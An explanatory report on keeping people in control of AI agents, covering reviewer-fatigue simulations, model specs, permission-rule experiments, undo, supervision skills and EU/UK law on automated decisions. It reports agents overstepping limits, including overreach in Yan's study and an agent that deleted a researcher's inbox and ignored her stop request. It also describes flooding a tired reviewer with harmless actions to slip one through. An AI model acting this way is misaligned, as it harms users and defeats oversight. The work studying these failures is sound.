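According to *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), most research on deferral also assumes that the person stays equally reliable. Turan describes two earlier systems as partial exceptions. FALCON includes curves for how people tire. DeCCaF keeps each expert's error rate fixed but limits how many cases each expert can take and counts some mistakes as worse than others.

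Turan applied these ideas to programming agents. A guard program gave each of 125 proposed actions a risk score from 0 to 100, then either allowed the action or sent it to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer's reliability after *ℓ* requests was

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

where *C* is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before tiring. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything dangerous in the first 25 requests, 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onwards. If the guard sends too few actions, it lets dangerous ones through itself. If it sends too many, the reviewer does.

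| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that go ahead at that share | Dangerous actions that go ahead if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit a reviewer like this by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. In the simulation, a guard that sent 88% of routine actions for review let the attack succeed 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A guard that sent 26% kept the reviewer from tiring until the attacker had added about 100. With enough harmless actions, the attack worked about as well against either guard.

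These results follow from the assumed fatigue curve, as Turan acknowledges, and nobody fitted that curve to data from real people. In the model, a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, but Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands early in their sessions. The formula also leaves out recovery after a break. Still, the simulation gives a reason to consider any harm to later answers when deciding whether a tool should ask a question.

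Making the reviewer's later answers less reliable can do more harm than the interruption itself. Suppose the reviewer is past capacity, so one more question makes each later answer 2 percentage points less reliable. If 20 later requests each have a 10% chance of being unwanted and would do 90 of harm, the extra expected harm is 20 × 0.02 × 0.10 × 90 = 3.6. Adding the original 2 brings the total harm from asking to 5.6. Even if the reviewer answered this question perfectly, it would be worth asking only when *p* was between 0.56 and 0.94, instead of between 0.20 and 0.98.

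Turan's study also found that it is hard to decide which actions count as risky. Three AI models playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer classified the same 125 actions. They agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. Simulated personalities are a poor substitute for people, but real users surely differ in their tolerance for risk too, which supports Horvitz's decision to let them set the thresholds.

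A tool also has to decide when to ask during a long task. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou et al., 2026) treats this as a problem of minimising time. Frequent confirmations interrupt the user, but if a confirmation comes late, the user may have to find an early mistake, correct it and redo the steps that followed.

A simplified case shows the trade-off. An agent takes 12 steps, each with a 5% chance of a mistake. A check takes the user one minute. If it reveals a mistake, the user redoes every step since the last check, at two minutes a step. If the user checks every *m* steps, the user's expected time for the whole task is 12 × [1/*m* + 2(1 − 0.95<sup>*m*</sup>)] minutes.

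| Check after every | Expected time spent checking and redoing |
|---|---|
| 1 step | 13.2 minutes |
| 3 steps | 7.4 minutes |
| 4 steps | 7.5 minutes |
| 6 steps | 8.4 minutes |
| 12 steps | 12.0 minutes |

Checking every third or fourth step takes little more than half as long as approving each one. But that calculation applies only when the user can redo any step. If step seven sends an email to a thousand customers, a check after step eight comes too late, so the agent has to stop for a check before step seven, even if none is scheduled there.

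### What developers tell their assistants

Developers of assistants built on language models describe in words when to act and when to ask, and train the models to behave that way. Few of these assistants calculate explicit expected values before each action. OpenAI's description is the Model Spec, which reached its eighth version in October 2026. Each principle in it has a level of authority. Nothing said in a conversation can override principles at the highest level, but users can set aside a "user-level" principle by explicitly saying so.

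In the revised Model Spec, OpenAI moved its principle on side effects from the highest level to the user level. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report, the assistant needs explicit and specific permission for side effects that would burden the user much more than the request naturally implies, or that would affect other people beyond what social norms allow. Where necessary, it should also show the user the trade-offs among cost, speed and quality.

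The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regretted the move, though according to an AI model he consulted, it made no functional difference given what users could already do. Letting users relax the principle gives them more control over how boldly an assistant acts on their behalf. This is a weaker argument for the move when those actions affect people outside the conversation, although other parts of the Spec still limit harm to them.

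For unclear, sensitive or expensive actions, OpenAI wants the assistant to state its assumption or ask, rather than decide silently. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes an example from the Spec, an agent that pays bills automatically but asks first if the payee's bank details have changed. Horvitz's rule gives the same answer under plausible numbers. Suppose paying a bill automatically saves the user £2 of effort, a payment to a fraudster loses £200, and a question costs 50p. If the user would spot the fraud, asking is better than paying whenever *p*, the probability that the bill is genuine, is below 0.9975. *p* may well be above that for an ordinary monthly bill, but probably isn't for one with new bank details.

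OpenAI also tells the assistant to separate what a user said from what it inferred, and not to treat a one-off request as a lasting preference. In another of the Spec's examples, a user who once asked the assistant not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a chocolate cake. Ordering it immediately would ignore the earlier request, and refusing would give that request too much weight. The Spec recommends asking whether this is a deliberate exception or the user would like to wait a little before deciding.

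According to the OpenAI passage that Mowshowitz quotes, an assistant should not treat a prediction of what the user might eventually decide as a decision already made. Horvitz's rule has no such restriction, so it would let a tool act on a sufficiently confident prediction even after the user had told it to ask. To leave the final decision to the user, a designer has to remove "act" from the tool's options when the user has told it to ask, however high *p* is.

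An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how an assistant and a user could agree on the scope of a task before it starts. The scope covers which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, what it may spend or change, and when it must stop and ask. In one example, a user wants a business trip to London. The assistant lists its assumptions, including non-stop flights, a $4,000 limit and 24 hours to finish booking, and asks once whether they are right. OpenAI warns against scopes so narrow that users have to confirm trivial actions, because people might get into the habit of confirming everything.

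The same version recommends making mistakes reversible before asking the user about them. An assistant told to clean up an inbox should offer to archive old promotional emails instead of deleting them, and show the list of newsletters before unsubscribing from any. Archiving makes a wrong guess less harmful, so the user can answer with less care.

The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 takes a similar approach to long tasks. Because waiting for a person can take a lot of time, Claude should look for ways to keep working, such as making its choices clear and reversible. But Anthropic asks for special caution before destructive actions, since that is when pausing is most likely to be worth the time. Claude should interpret unclear instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and ask for clarification when they are genuinely ambiguous. Mowshowitz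 describes OpenAI's document as rules of action and Anthropic's as more concerned with character and virtue.

Microsoft has drafted a 37-page code of conduct to guide the development of its own AI models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The trade publication THE Journal reported in September 2026, in "Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control", that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model should fail a task rather than work around the rules. In Horvitz's terms, success can never be valuable enough to justify breaking a rule. A fixed limit is easier to check than a calculation and doesn't depend on the model estimating *p* correctly, but it will leave some harmless tasks unfinished.

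All three companies describe intended behaviour, which models may not follow. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and Microsoft had not yet used its draft in training. Agents have sometimes treated routine instructions as permission to do much more than the user meant. Hard cases need guidance most, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult decisions. Nearly everyone would want a tool to ask about changed bank details. An instruction to "tidy up the project folder" is harder, because how much the tool should ask depends on what is in the folder and who else uses it.

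### Why the request has to be honest

A question protects the user only if their answer can depend on whether the tool's assumption is true. Suppose the assistant has inferred from an old email that the traveller's meeting is on Thursday, but isn't sure. If it asks, "Shall I book the Thursday flight, which arrives before your meeting?", it doesn't tell the traveller what to check. It could instead explain, "I took Thursday from last week's email, but your calendar shows no meeting that day," so the traveller knows to check the date of the meeting.

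If the first wording leads the traveller to approve every booking with a wrong date, they stop none of those mistakes, so *c* is 0 and asking loses 2 and gains nothing. A record of approvals would look the same in both cases, because the assistant still asked and the traveller still said yes. A tool that hides its uncertainty can therefore make a person appear to be in control when they aren't.

The traveller also needs to know about other options. A truthful description of one flight can mislead if the assistant leaves out a cheaper one it found that arrives at the same time. The Greenfields analysts had a similar problem, because the agent often argued for its own side before they had heard a case for the alternative. OpenAI's Spec addresses part of this with an instruction to briefly outline the important trade-offs when several approaches are reasonable and the user would probably want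 to compare them.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the Spec's standard of honesty as truthfulness about what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. Users need all three when they are asked to approve an action. A traveller who knows that the assistant is unsure of the date can check the calendar, and one who knows that it has already cancelled the old ticket will understand that refusing the new one won't keep the old one. OpenAI also wants models to answer fully and accurately when users ask how they used remembered information. But users are unlikely to ask unless they suspect a wrong assumption, so the assistant has to volunteer any doubts that could change their decision.

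A tool can't usefully raise every doubt. Ten warnings about seat width and possible delays would distract users from the one about the date, and users would learn to skip them. A doubt is relevant if it could reasonably change the answer. To judge that, the tool has to estimate what the user cares about, and it may get this wrong because it needed to ask precisely when it didn't know.

Even an honest assistant can't report a mistake it has no indication of, so the traveller still needs to be able to check the date against the airline's page or the calendar. But if the assistant says honestly where it got the date, the traveller at least knows which of the two to open.

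## Can people keep control without approving each action?

A traveller who confirms the date once, sets a price limit and can cancel within a day has a good deal of control over a booking without approving each step. Designers can let people decide in advance, by approving a plan or writing rules, or during or after the work, by interrupting or undoing it. They can also hand the decision to other software. Each method keeps some of the five parts of user control and weakens others.

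| Alternative | What the person keeps | What the person gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a plan | A veto over the approach, before work starts | Vetoes over single actions |
| Standing rules | Limits on whole classes of action | A judgement on each case, unless the rule is to ask |
| Automated review | The goal, and the power to stop the work | Most vetoes, and often a view of what the reviewer allowed |
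| Undo | The power to correct a result | The veto, and anything nobody can reverse |
| Watching and interrupting | A view of the work, and the power to stop it | The veto over anything that happens before they react |

### Approving a plan

An agent that presents a plan describes the steps it intends to take and waits for the person to accept, change or reject them. A single decision then covers the whole task. Rejecting a plan also leaves little to undo, because the agent hasn't yet moved any files or cancelled a ticket. Claude Code's users seem to use this veto, since they rejected 39% of plans.

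A plan limits the agent only if someone or something compares its later actions with what the person approved. In the invoice case, a plan to "reconcile the invoices and email the auditor a summary" would have looked harmless, but the agent could still have attached the raw rows. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reports that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, so approving a plan may make people less attentive to the steps that follow.

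Plans also go out of date. An agent may discover the real choices only after it has opened the files, so a person who has approved a plan may still have to make important decisions later. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code's most common reason for stopping work on its own, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches.

### Rules written in advance

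Standing rules let people decide in advance, rather than while a half-finished task waits for their answer. Ting Yan's experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* compared such rules with per-action approval and automated review. The 113 participants lived in the United States and did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same scripted day of 18 actions, which included sorting an inbox, getting to the airport and finishing trip plans.

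Eleven of the actions were part of the user's request, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach. The assistant tried to call the airport, buy $12 travel insurance and a $25 lounge pass, and permanently delete an old work timesheet. It also tried to announce publicly that the user was travelling, and to read the user's bank transactions and private messages.

People in one group decided whether to allow or deny each of the 18 actions. For a second group, an AI model reviewed the actions first, allowed eight and left the other ten to the participant. Before the day began, each person in the third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. Five required actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

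| | Per-action approval | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when the person was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Nearly all the required actions went ahead in the first two groups, so their protection did not come from refusing everything.

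The rules did little because most of them left each decision to the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four categories. Under the "ask" rules, participants were prompted about 199 attempts at overreach and approved 133. Only 15 more went ahead automatically under "allow".

People with rules approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about, while people with no rules approved two fifths, which is harder to explain. Part of the difference could come from who saw the prompts, since anyone who had chosen "never" for private information was not asked about it. But this can't explain the whole difference, because even counting the attempts that "never" blocked, 60% of the overreach went ahead in the rules group, compared with 40% with per-action approval. Perhaps choosing "ask"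 made people feel that they had already been careful, but the experiment did not test this.

Approving overreach wasn't always a mistake. Yan defined overreach by the assigned task, so a participant might have been glad of the insurance even though it counted as overreach. All 31 people in the rules group who were asked about calling the airport said yes. Other approvals are more troubling. Before the simulated day, participants said what they would want in eight similar situations. People in the rules group later received 56 prompts about overreach of a kind they themselves had said the assistant should "never" attempt, and they approved 24. They may have changed their minds on seeing the details, or been less careful because no real money or messages were at risk.

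Recruitment complicates the comparison. Yan first assigned people to the groups at random, but later recruited 19 more for the rules group alone, bringing it to 35. Among the 94 people from the first round, the gap between the rules and per-action approval groups was larger, at 25.0 points, so the later recruits did not create it. But the first round was also uneven, with only 16 people in the rules group and 34 and 44 in the others, instead of about 31 in each. If more people dropped out while writing and using rules than in the other groups, those who finished may have been unusual.

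Participants in all three groups reported feeling a lot of control, and their ratings did not differ reliably. As with the placebo settings in the social media study, their sense of control was a poor indicator of how much the design protected them.

The time saved was also uncertain, at about 13 seconds with a confidence interval that included zero. Writing the rules took roughly 31 seconds, estimated by subtracting the time the group spent on prompts from its total time. On a second day with the same rules, people would skip that step and might spend about 98 seconds, compared with 142 for approving everything. Rules would therefore save more time with longer use, if people kept them.

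Firmer rules would block more, but a "never" rule for a category as broad as "spend money" would have stopped both the ride to the airport and the lounge pass. Yan suggests that software could detect when someone repeatedly approves messages to one recipient and offer a narrower rule for that recipient, which the user would have to confirm. Before a user chooses "ask", the software could also show examples of what that setting would send back for approval.

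Software also has to recognise which actions a rule covers. Yan built a separate program that uses a language model to sort an agent's tools by their consequences. When Yan simulated "never" rules, the program failed to block 14% of the tools in a forbidden category and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user cut the missed tools to 11% but raised the wrongly blocked ones to 7%. The program also classified some ambiguous tools differently from one run to the next.

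A *sandbox* avoids much of this by isolating an agent's tools so that they can't reach files or networks outside a set area, whatever anyone approves later. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. A sandbox also doesn't prevent harmful actions inside that area, so an agent with access to a shared folder can still delete a colleague's files.

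### Giving the veto to a reviewer

In coding tests, automated reviewers blocked most obviously dangerous commands but missed many actions that broke a rule the user had never stated.

In Yan's second group, the reviewing model flagged all seven overreach actions, and the participants then approved 46% of them. If the model had blocked the flagged actions instead of referring them to the participants, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three required actions, including the ride to the airport. Referring a doubtful case to the user is therefore useful only when the user has information the model lacks, such as whether they want the lounge pass. Overreach was easier to detect here than in the coding tests because the model could compare each action with a clearly stated task.

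A user who hands the veto to a reviewer still needs to see how the reviewer used it. A short list of the actions the reviewer allowed, with the doubtful ones first, would preserve some of the user's oversight. Without one, the user learns about a wrong approval only from its effects.

### Undoing afterwards

Undo lets people correct the result of an action, but not veto the action beforehand. It suits agents because most of their actions are reversible. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of nearly a million sampled tool uses by customers' agents were irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

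At that rate, a task of 300 actions would include two or three irreversible ones. Asking people to approve only those, at 33 seconds each, would take about 80 seconds, compared with 2.8 hours for all 300. People might also read the prompts if they saw so few. Letting people undo most actions and requiring approval for the rest looks like one of the least demanding ways to keep a useful veto, but no experiment has yet compared it with the alternatives.

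The 0.8% figure calls for some caution because an AI model classified each action separately, without seeing how the actions fitted together. Nearly half of the actions came from software engineering, where developers routinely save earlier versions of their work. Reversibility also depends on what counts as harm. Reading someone's private messages leaves the mailbox unchanged, but nobody can undo the loss of privacy. Similarly, a public post can be deleted, but people may already have seen it.

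Undo fails if the person doesn't notice the mistake, or notices only after other work depends on it. If an agent renames a file at step 7 and refers to the new name in the next twenty steps, restoring the old name breaks those steps. Designers can reduce this problem by grouping related actions so that users can reverse them together. Yan proposes letting users cancel reversible actions during a short countdown and undo them afterward, but the countdown helps only users who are watching the screen.

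### Watching, with the power to interrupt

In early 2026, before auto mode became the default, Anthropic published data on how people supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned off all approvals in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns (stretches of work from when the agent starts to when it stops) that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%.

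Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. It concludes that effective oversight requires "being in a position to intervene when it matters" rather than approving every action. The company sells the agent, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the figures are evidence against the idea that experienced users simply stop paying attention.

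These figures are weaker evidence that experienced users supervise well. The Decoder, a technology news site, remarked that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one without interrupting, so some of the extra interruptions may only replace refusals. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so those who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day and are hardly typical.

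About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, users already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct the agent in about 3% of turns, but nobody knows how many turns needed correction.

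An agent can help people keep control by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic warns that Claude Code may not have stopped at the right moments. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Less intervention can therefore accompany better results, though an AI model judged success.

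Long turns are harder to watch. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) cited studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. An agent's log is busier than those displays, so the limit may differ, but few people will read one for 45 minutes.

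People also need a reliable way to interrupt an agent. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Because an agent may fail to follow instructions given in the conversation, a dependable stop button has to work from outside the agent, by cutting off its access to its tools.

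### Questions before answers

People who approve plans or answer occasional prompts still have to think about them, and explanations don't reliably make them do so. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises research in which explanations could make people more likely to accept recommendations, even wrong ones. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem.

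A *cognitive forcing function* makes people think before they can continue. For example, the software may hide its recommendation until they have recorded their own judgement. In an experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that such designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did. But people often found the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on AI plans. In the experiment, 214 people did writing tasks with an AI that produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another considered what would happen if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. For the Lisbon trip, a question of the first kind might be whether the plan assumes the meeting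 is on Thursday. A question of the second kind might be how the result would change if the assistant sorted flights by arrival time.

The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to mental effort. Asking both kinds had no clear benefit and may have done harm. Yet users thought the what-if questions were more helpful. A company that chose between the designs by asking its customers would probably pick the less effective one.

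*Reflection Machines* (Haselager, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2023) proposes pairing a decision-support system with a second program that presents questions about the person's decision. A doctor, for example, would first see the system's usual recommendation. The second program, the reflection machine, would then present questions about the weakest evidence for the doctor's choice, the strongest evidence for the alternative, or a missing test that could have changed the recommendation.

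Their example is a 40-year-old man whose back pain spread to both legs when he walked and eased when he rested. A real decision-support tool put his chance of benefiting from surgery at 28%, so the surgeon sent him to a programme of physical and psychological treatment, which did not relieve the pain. A physiotherapist there wondered whether he had spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spine. A scan confirmed it, and three months after surgery his symptoms had gone. Haselager and colleagues hope that a reflection machine could have raised the physiotherapist's question at the first appointment.

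According to Haselager and colleagues, a program that can raise the right question may still make the wrong recommendation, because the recommendation relies on statistics from past patients, and many causes of back pain are too rare or too hard to quantify. The program can point the doctor to a symptom without calculating what it implies. The researchers acknowledge that a reflection machine could become another black box, and they had not yet tested one on patients with back pain. The idea would suit the Greenfields trial, where analysts mostly heard one side and could have used a program that presented the other.

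An assistant can also check with people before it steers a conversation. In *Why This and Not That?* (2026), an assistant helps someone think through a decision and pauses whenever it would normally change the topic without saying so. It describes the pattern it sees in the person's thinking, asks whether they recognise it, and lets them choose what to explore next. This gives the person control over a choice they would not otherwise have known about.

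Forcing people to think does not always work. *AI Watchdog* mentions a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who may also be the most likely to accept a suggestion unread. The questions also take time. Asking one about a plan is reasonable, but asking one about each of 300 actions would bring back approval fatigue and require more effort than simple approval.

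### Do supervisors keep the skill they need?

All these designs rely on a person who can recognise a bad plan, write a sensible rule or tell when to interrupt. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation itself weakens that ability. She was writing about chemical plants and cockpits, where computers ran the process and people took over when something went wrong.

She argues first that operators can lose their skill without practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects repeatedly. After years of watching a computer do this, the experienced operator may be a beginner again. But operators have to take over when something unusual has happened, which is when they need more skill than average. They also need to know the current state of the plant. Operators who ran a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30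 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone called to an emergency doesn't have that time.

Watching for faults is no easier. Managers can require operators to keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operator has no sound basis for judging which of its decisions to accept. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". For the operator to follow the details, the computer would have to use methods and a speed that a person could keep up with, even if those were less efficient.

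She also saw that the skill of the first generation of supervisors would hide the problem. They had run the plants by hand, and the automated systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators would never acquire. Today's senior programmers likewise learned to write code before agents wrote it for them, so their success at supervising agents is weak evidence of how well people trained with agents will do.

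Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents and summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". They add that developers can use people's approvals to train the next version of an agent, which had no equivalent in chemical plants. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. The next users will find it harder to spot a problem, and their approvals will be even less reliable as evidence.

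Mitchell and colleagues predict that this feedback loop could occur. Their evidence that people lose skills is stronger for automation in general than for agents, where much of it comes from developers' own accounts and early studies. In Anthropic's data, users interrupted more often as they gained experience, which seems to count against the prediction. But those data cover months, while skills may fade over years, and interrupting more often does not show that people can still write or judge the code without help.

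Critics might also reply that people will adapt, as they learned not to trust every search result. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns pages for people to judge, whereas an agent takes actions and asks people to authorise them. Following a many-step plan as an agent carries it out is harder than judging search results, and agents are changing faster than people can learn their weaknesses.

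Bainbridge's older suggestion was that operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. She knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch it to manual, so some operators evidently want the practice. Mitchell and colleagues likewise recommend regular work without AI, as well as breaks, rotation between tasks and an end to targets that reward output alone. They also suggest that agents present related changes together, so that a reviewer can judge a finished piece of work.

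Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the reviewer catches them, much as Anthropic planted dangerous commands. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often just to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Telling reviewers that some errors are planted might reduce that problem. But an employer could use the results to punish people, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance.

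The remedies can backfire too. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend Bainbridge's idea from automation to the usual fixes for its problems, including training, procedures and design. Bainbridge herself had noticed that companies trained operators to follow instructions, then relied on them to think for themselves when the instructions didn't cover a situation. A checklist for reviewing an agent's work could have the same effect if people came to look only for what was on it.

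### Leaving the person out

One reply to Bainbridge is that, because people make poor monitors, they should sometimes not monitor at all. People watch a machine closely if it often fails, but they become complacent when it nearly always works. This is dangerous if the remaining failures are serious and a person could have prevented them. But complacency matters much less if the machine makes considerably fewer mistakes than a skilled person. For example, few drivers supervise an automatic gearbox, and doing so would not make roads safer.

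On this view, designers should divide a task between people and machines. Machines should fully take over the parts they do clearly better, and people should have whole parts of their own instead of a screen to watch. Experts should generally stay in charge of high-stakes work that no machine yet does better than they do. Dividing tasks this way is consistent with the finding that people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task.

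New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation designed a system along these lines in 2018. The corporation receives about two million injury claims a year and accepts about 96% of them. A program trained on past claims would approve the simple ones immediately and send complicated ones to staff. It could not decline a claim. If it wrongly approved one, the corporation would lose some money, but no injured person would lose their cover through its mistake. Staff would spend their time on the claims that needed judgement instead of checking each approval.

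It is hard to establish that a machine is clearly better than people, and to notice if that changes. A company can compare an agent with its staff while the staff still do the work. Ten years after handing the work over, it may have nobody left to compare the agent with, and the agent's past success may not continue if conditions change. The company would need to keep testing the agent on cases with known answers, and to keep a few people in practice for cases where no answer is known.

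Many parts of an agent's work have known answers, such as converting a file to another format or checking that a column of figures adds up. Other parts, like the traveller's choice about dinner in Lisbon, depend on what the user wants, and no test can show that a machine is clearly better at those.

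## What does the law accept as human control?

New Zealand's claims software could approve an injury claim but not decline one, so a person made every refusal. European data protection law is likewise most concerned with decisions that can seriously harm someone, such as refusing a loan or rejecting a job application. It protects the applicant, not the employee who uses the software. A company could try to satisfy such a law by having an employee click "confirm", so courts and regulators have had to work out how much the employee must do.

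### Decisions made by software alone

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. It covers decisions about a person that are "based solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

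Article 22 still applies if an employee approves every score without considering it, even though the article covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) quotes 2017 guidelines in which the EU's data protection authorities required human involvement to be meaningful and "not a token review".

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions that no person had reviewed. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software deactivated drivers' accounts when it flagged possible fraud or when customers' ratings fell too low, and the drivers lost their income from the platform. The French regulator, which had passed on complaints from more than 170 drivers, described a "complete absence of human intervention" in *Automated decisions* (2026). *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over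 automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Dutch authority's deputy chair said a human being should have looked at the decisions first. Under the 2017 guidelines, a quick look would not have been enough. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed against the fine, and no court has given a final ruling, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

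### When a score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a person known in the case as OQ, who then asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave a general explanation but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

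The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score to begin, carry out or end a contract with the person. Otherwise, SCHUFA could say that it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

In effect, the Court looked for real rather than formal authority. The bank had the right to grant the loan, but a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases" (quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*). Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the Court took this description from the German court that referred the case.

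The judgment sets no threshold for how often a bank must follow a score to count as drawing on it "strongly", and a percentage could not settle the matter. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, cites an external audit in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The audit found that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a program that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. Like the 97% approval rate in Claude Code, that figure alone doesn't show whether the officers were checking the recommendations.

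The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, which applies even if nobody invokes it, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* points out. It sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption allowed the scoring. In a later case in February 2025, the Court ruled that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied to someone's data. An organisation that considers these a trade secret must put that claim before an authority or court rather than simply refuse to answer.

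The rule may still change. According to Rijo's explainer, the European Commission has tried to alter the reading of Article 22 as a prohibition. White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that EU governments agreed a negotiating position on a wider package of GDPR amendments in October 2026 but still had to negotiate the final text.

### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

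The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Organisations can now let software make most significant decisions if they tell those affected about the decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive information, such as health data.

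These safeguards apply if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. The Act doesn't define the phrase, but it requires considering how far the decision relies on profiling. In its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, says the reviewer should understand the system and its limits, consider the relevant facts, and have the authority to change the outcome. They should review every decision before it affects anyone, and the organisation should keep a record of what they did. The table applies the ICO's examples.

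| What the person does | Is it meaningful involvement? |
|---|---|
| Reviews an employee's clocking-in data before deciding whether to issue a warning | Yes |
| Weighs each job candidate's score, answers and CV before deciding | Yes |
| Glances at the low-scoring candidates and rejects them | No |
| Spot-checks some of the decisions | Not for the decisions left unchecked |
| Looks at a customer's case only if the customer complains | No |
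| Designs the system, or enters the data | No |

The third row comes from the ICO's inquiry into recruitment software. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO reports that most employers thought their tools only supported decisions. Managers saw each candidate's score and chose whom to take forward. But the ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. In one case study, a manager is trained to review everyone but reads the "green" applications and only glances at the "red" ones, so the manager makes a real decision only about the green candidates and the software in effect rejects the red ones.

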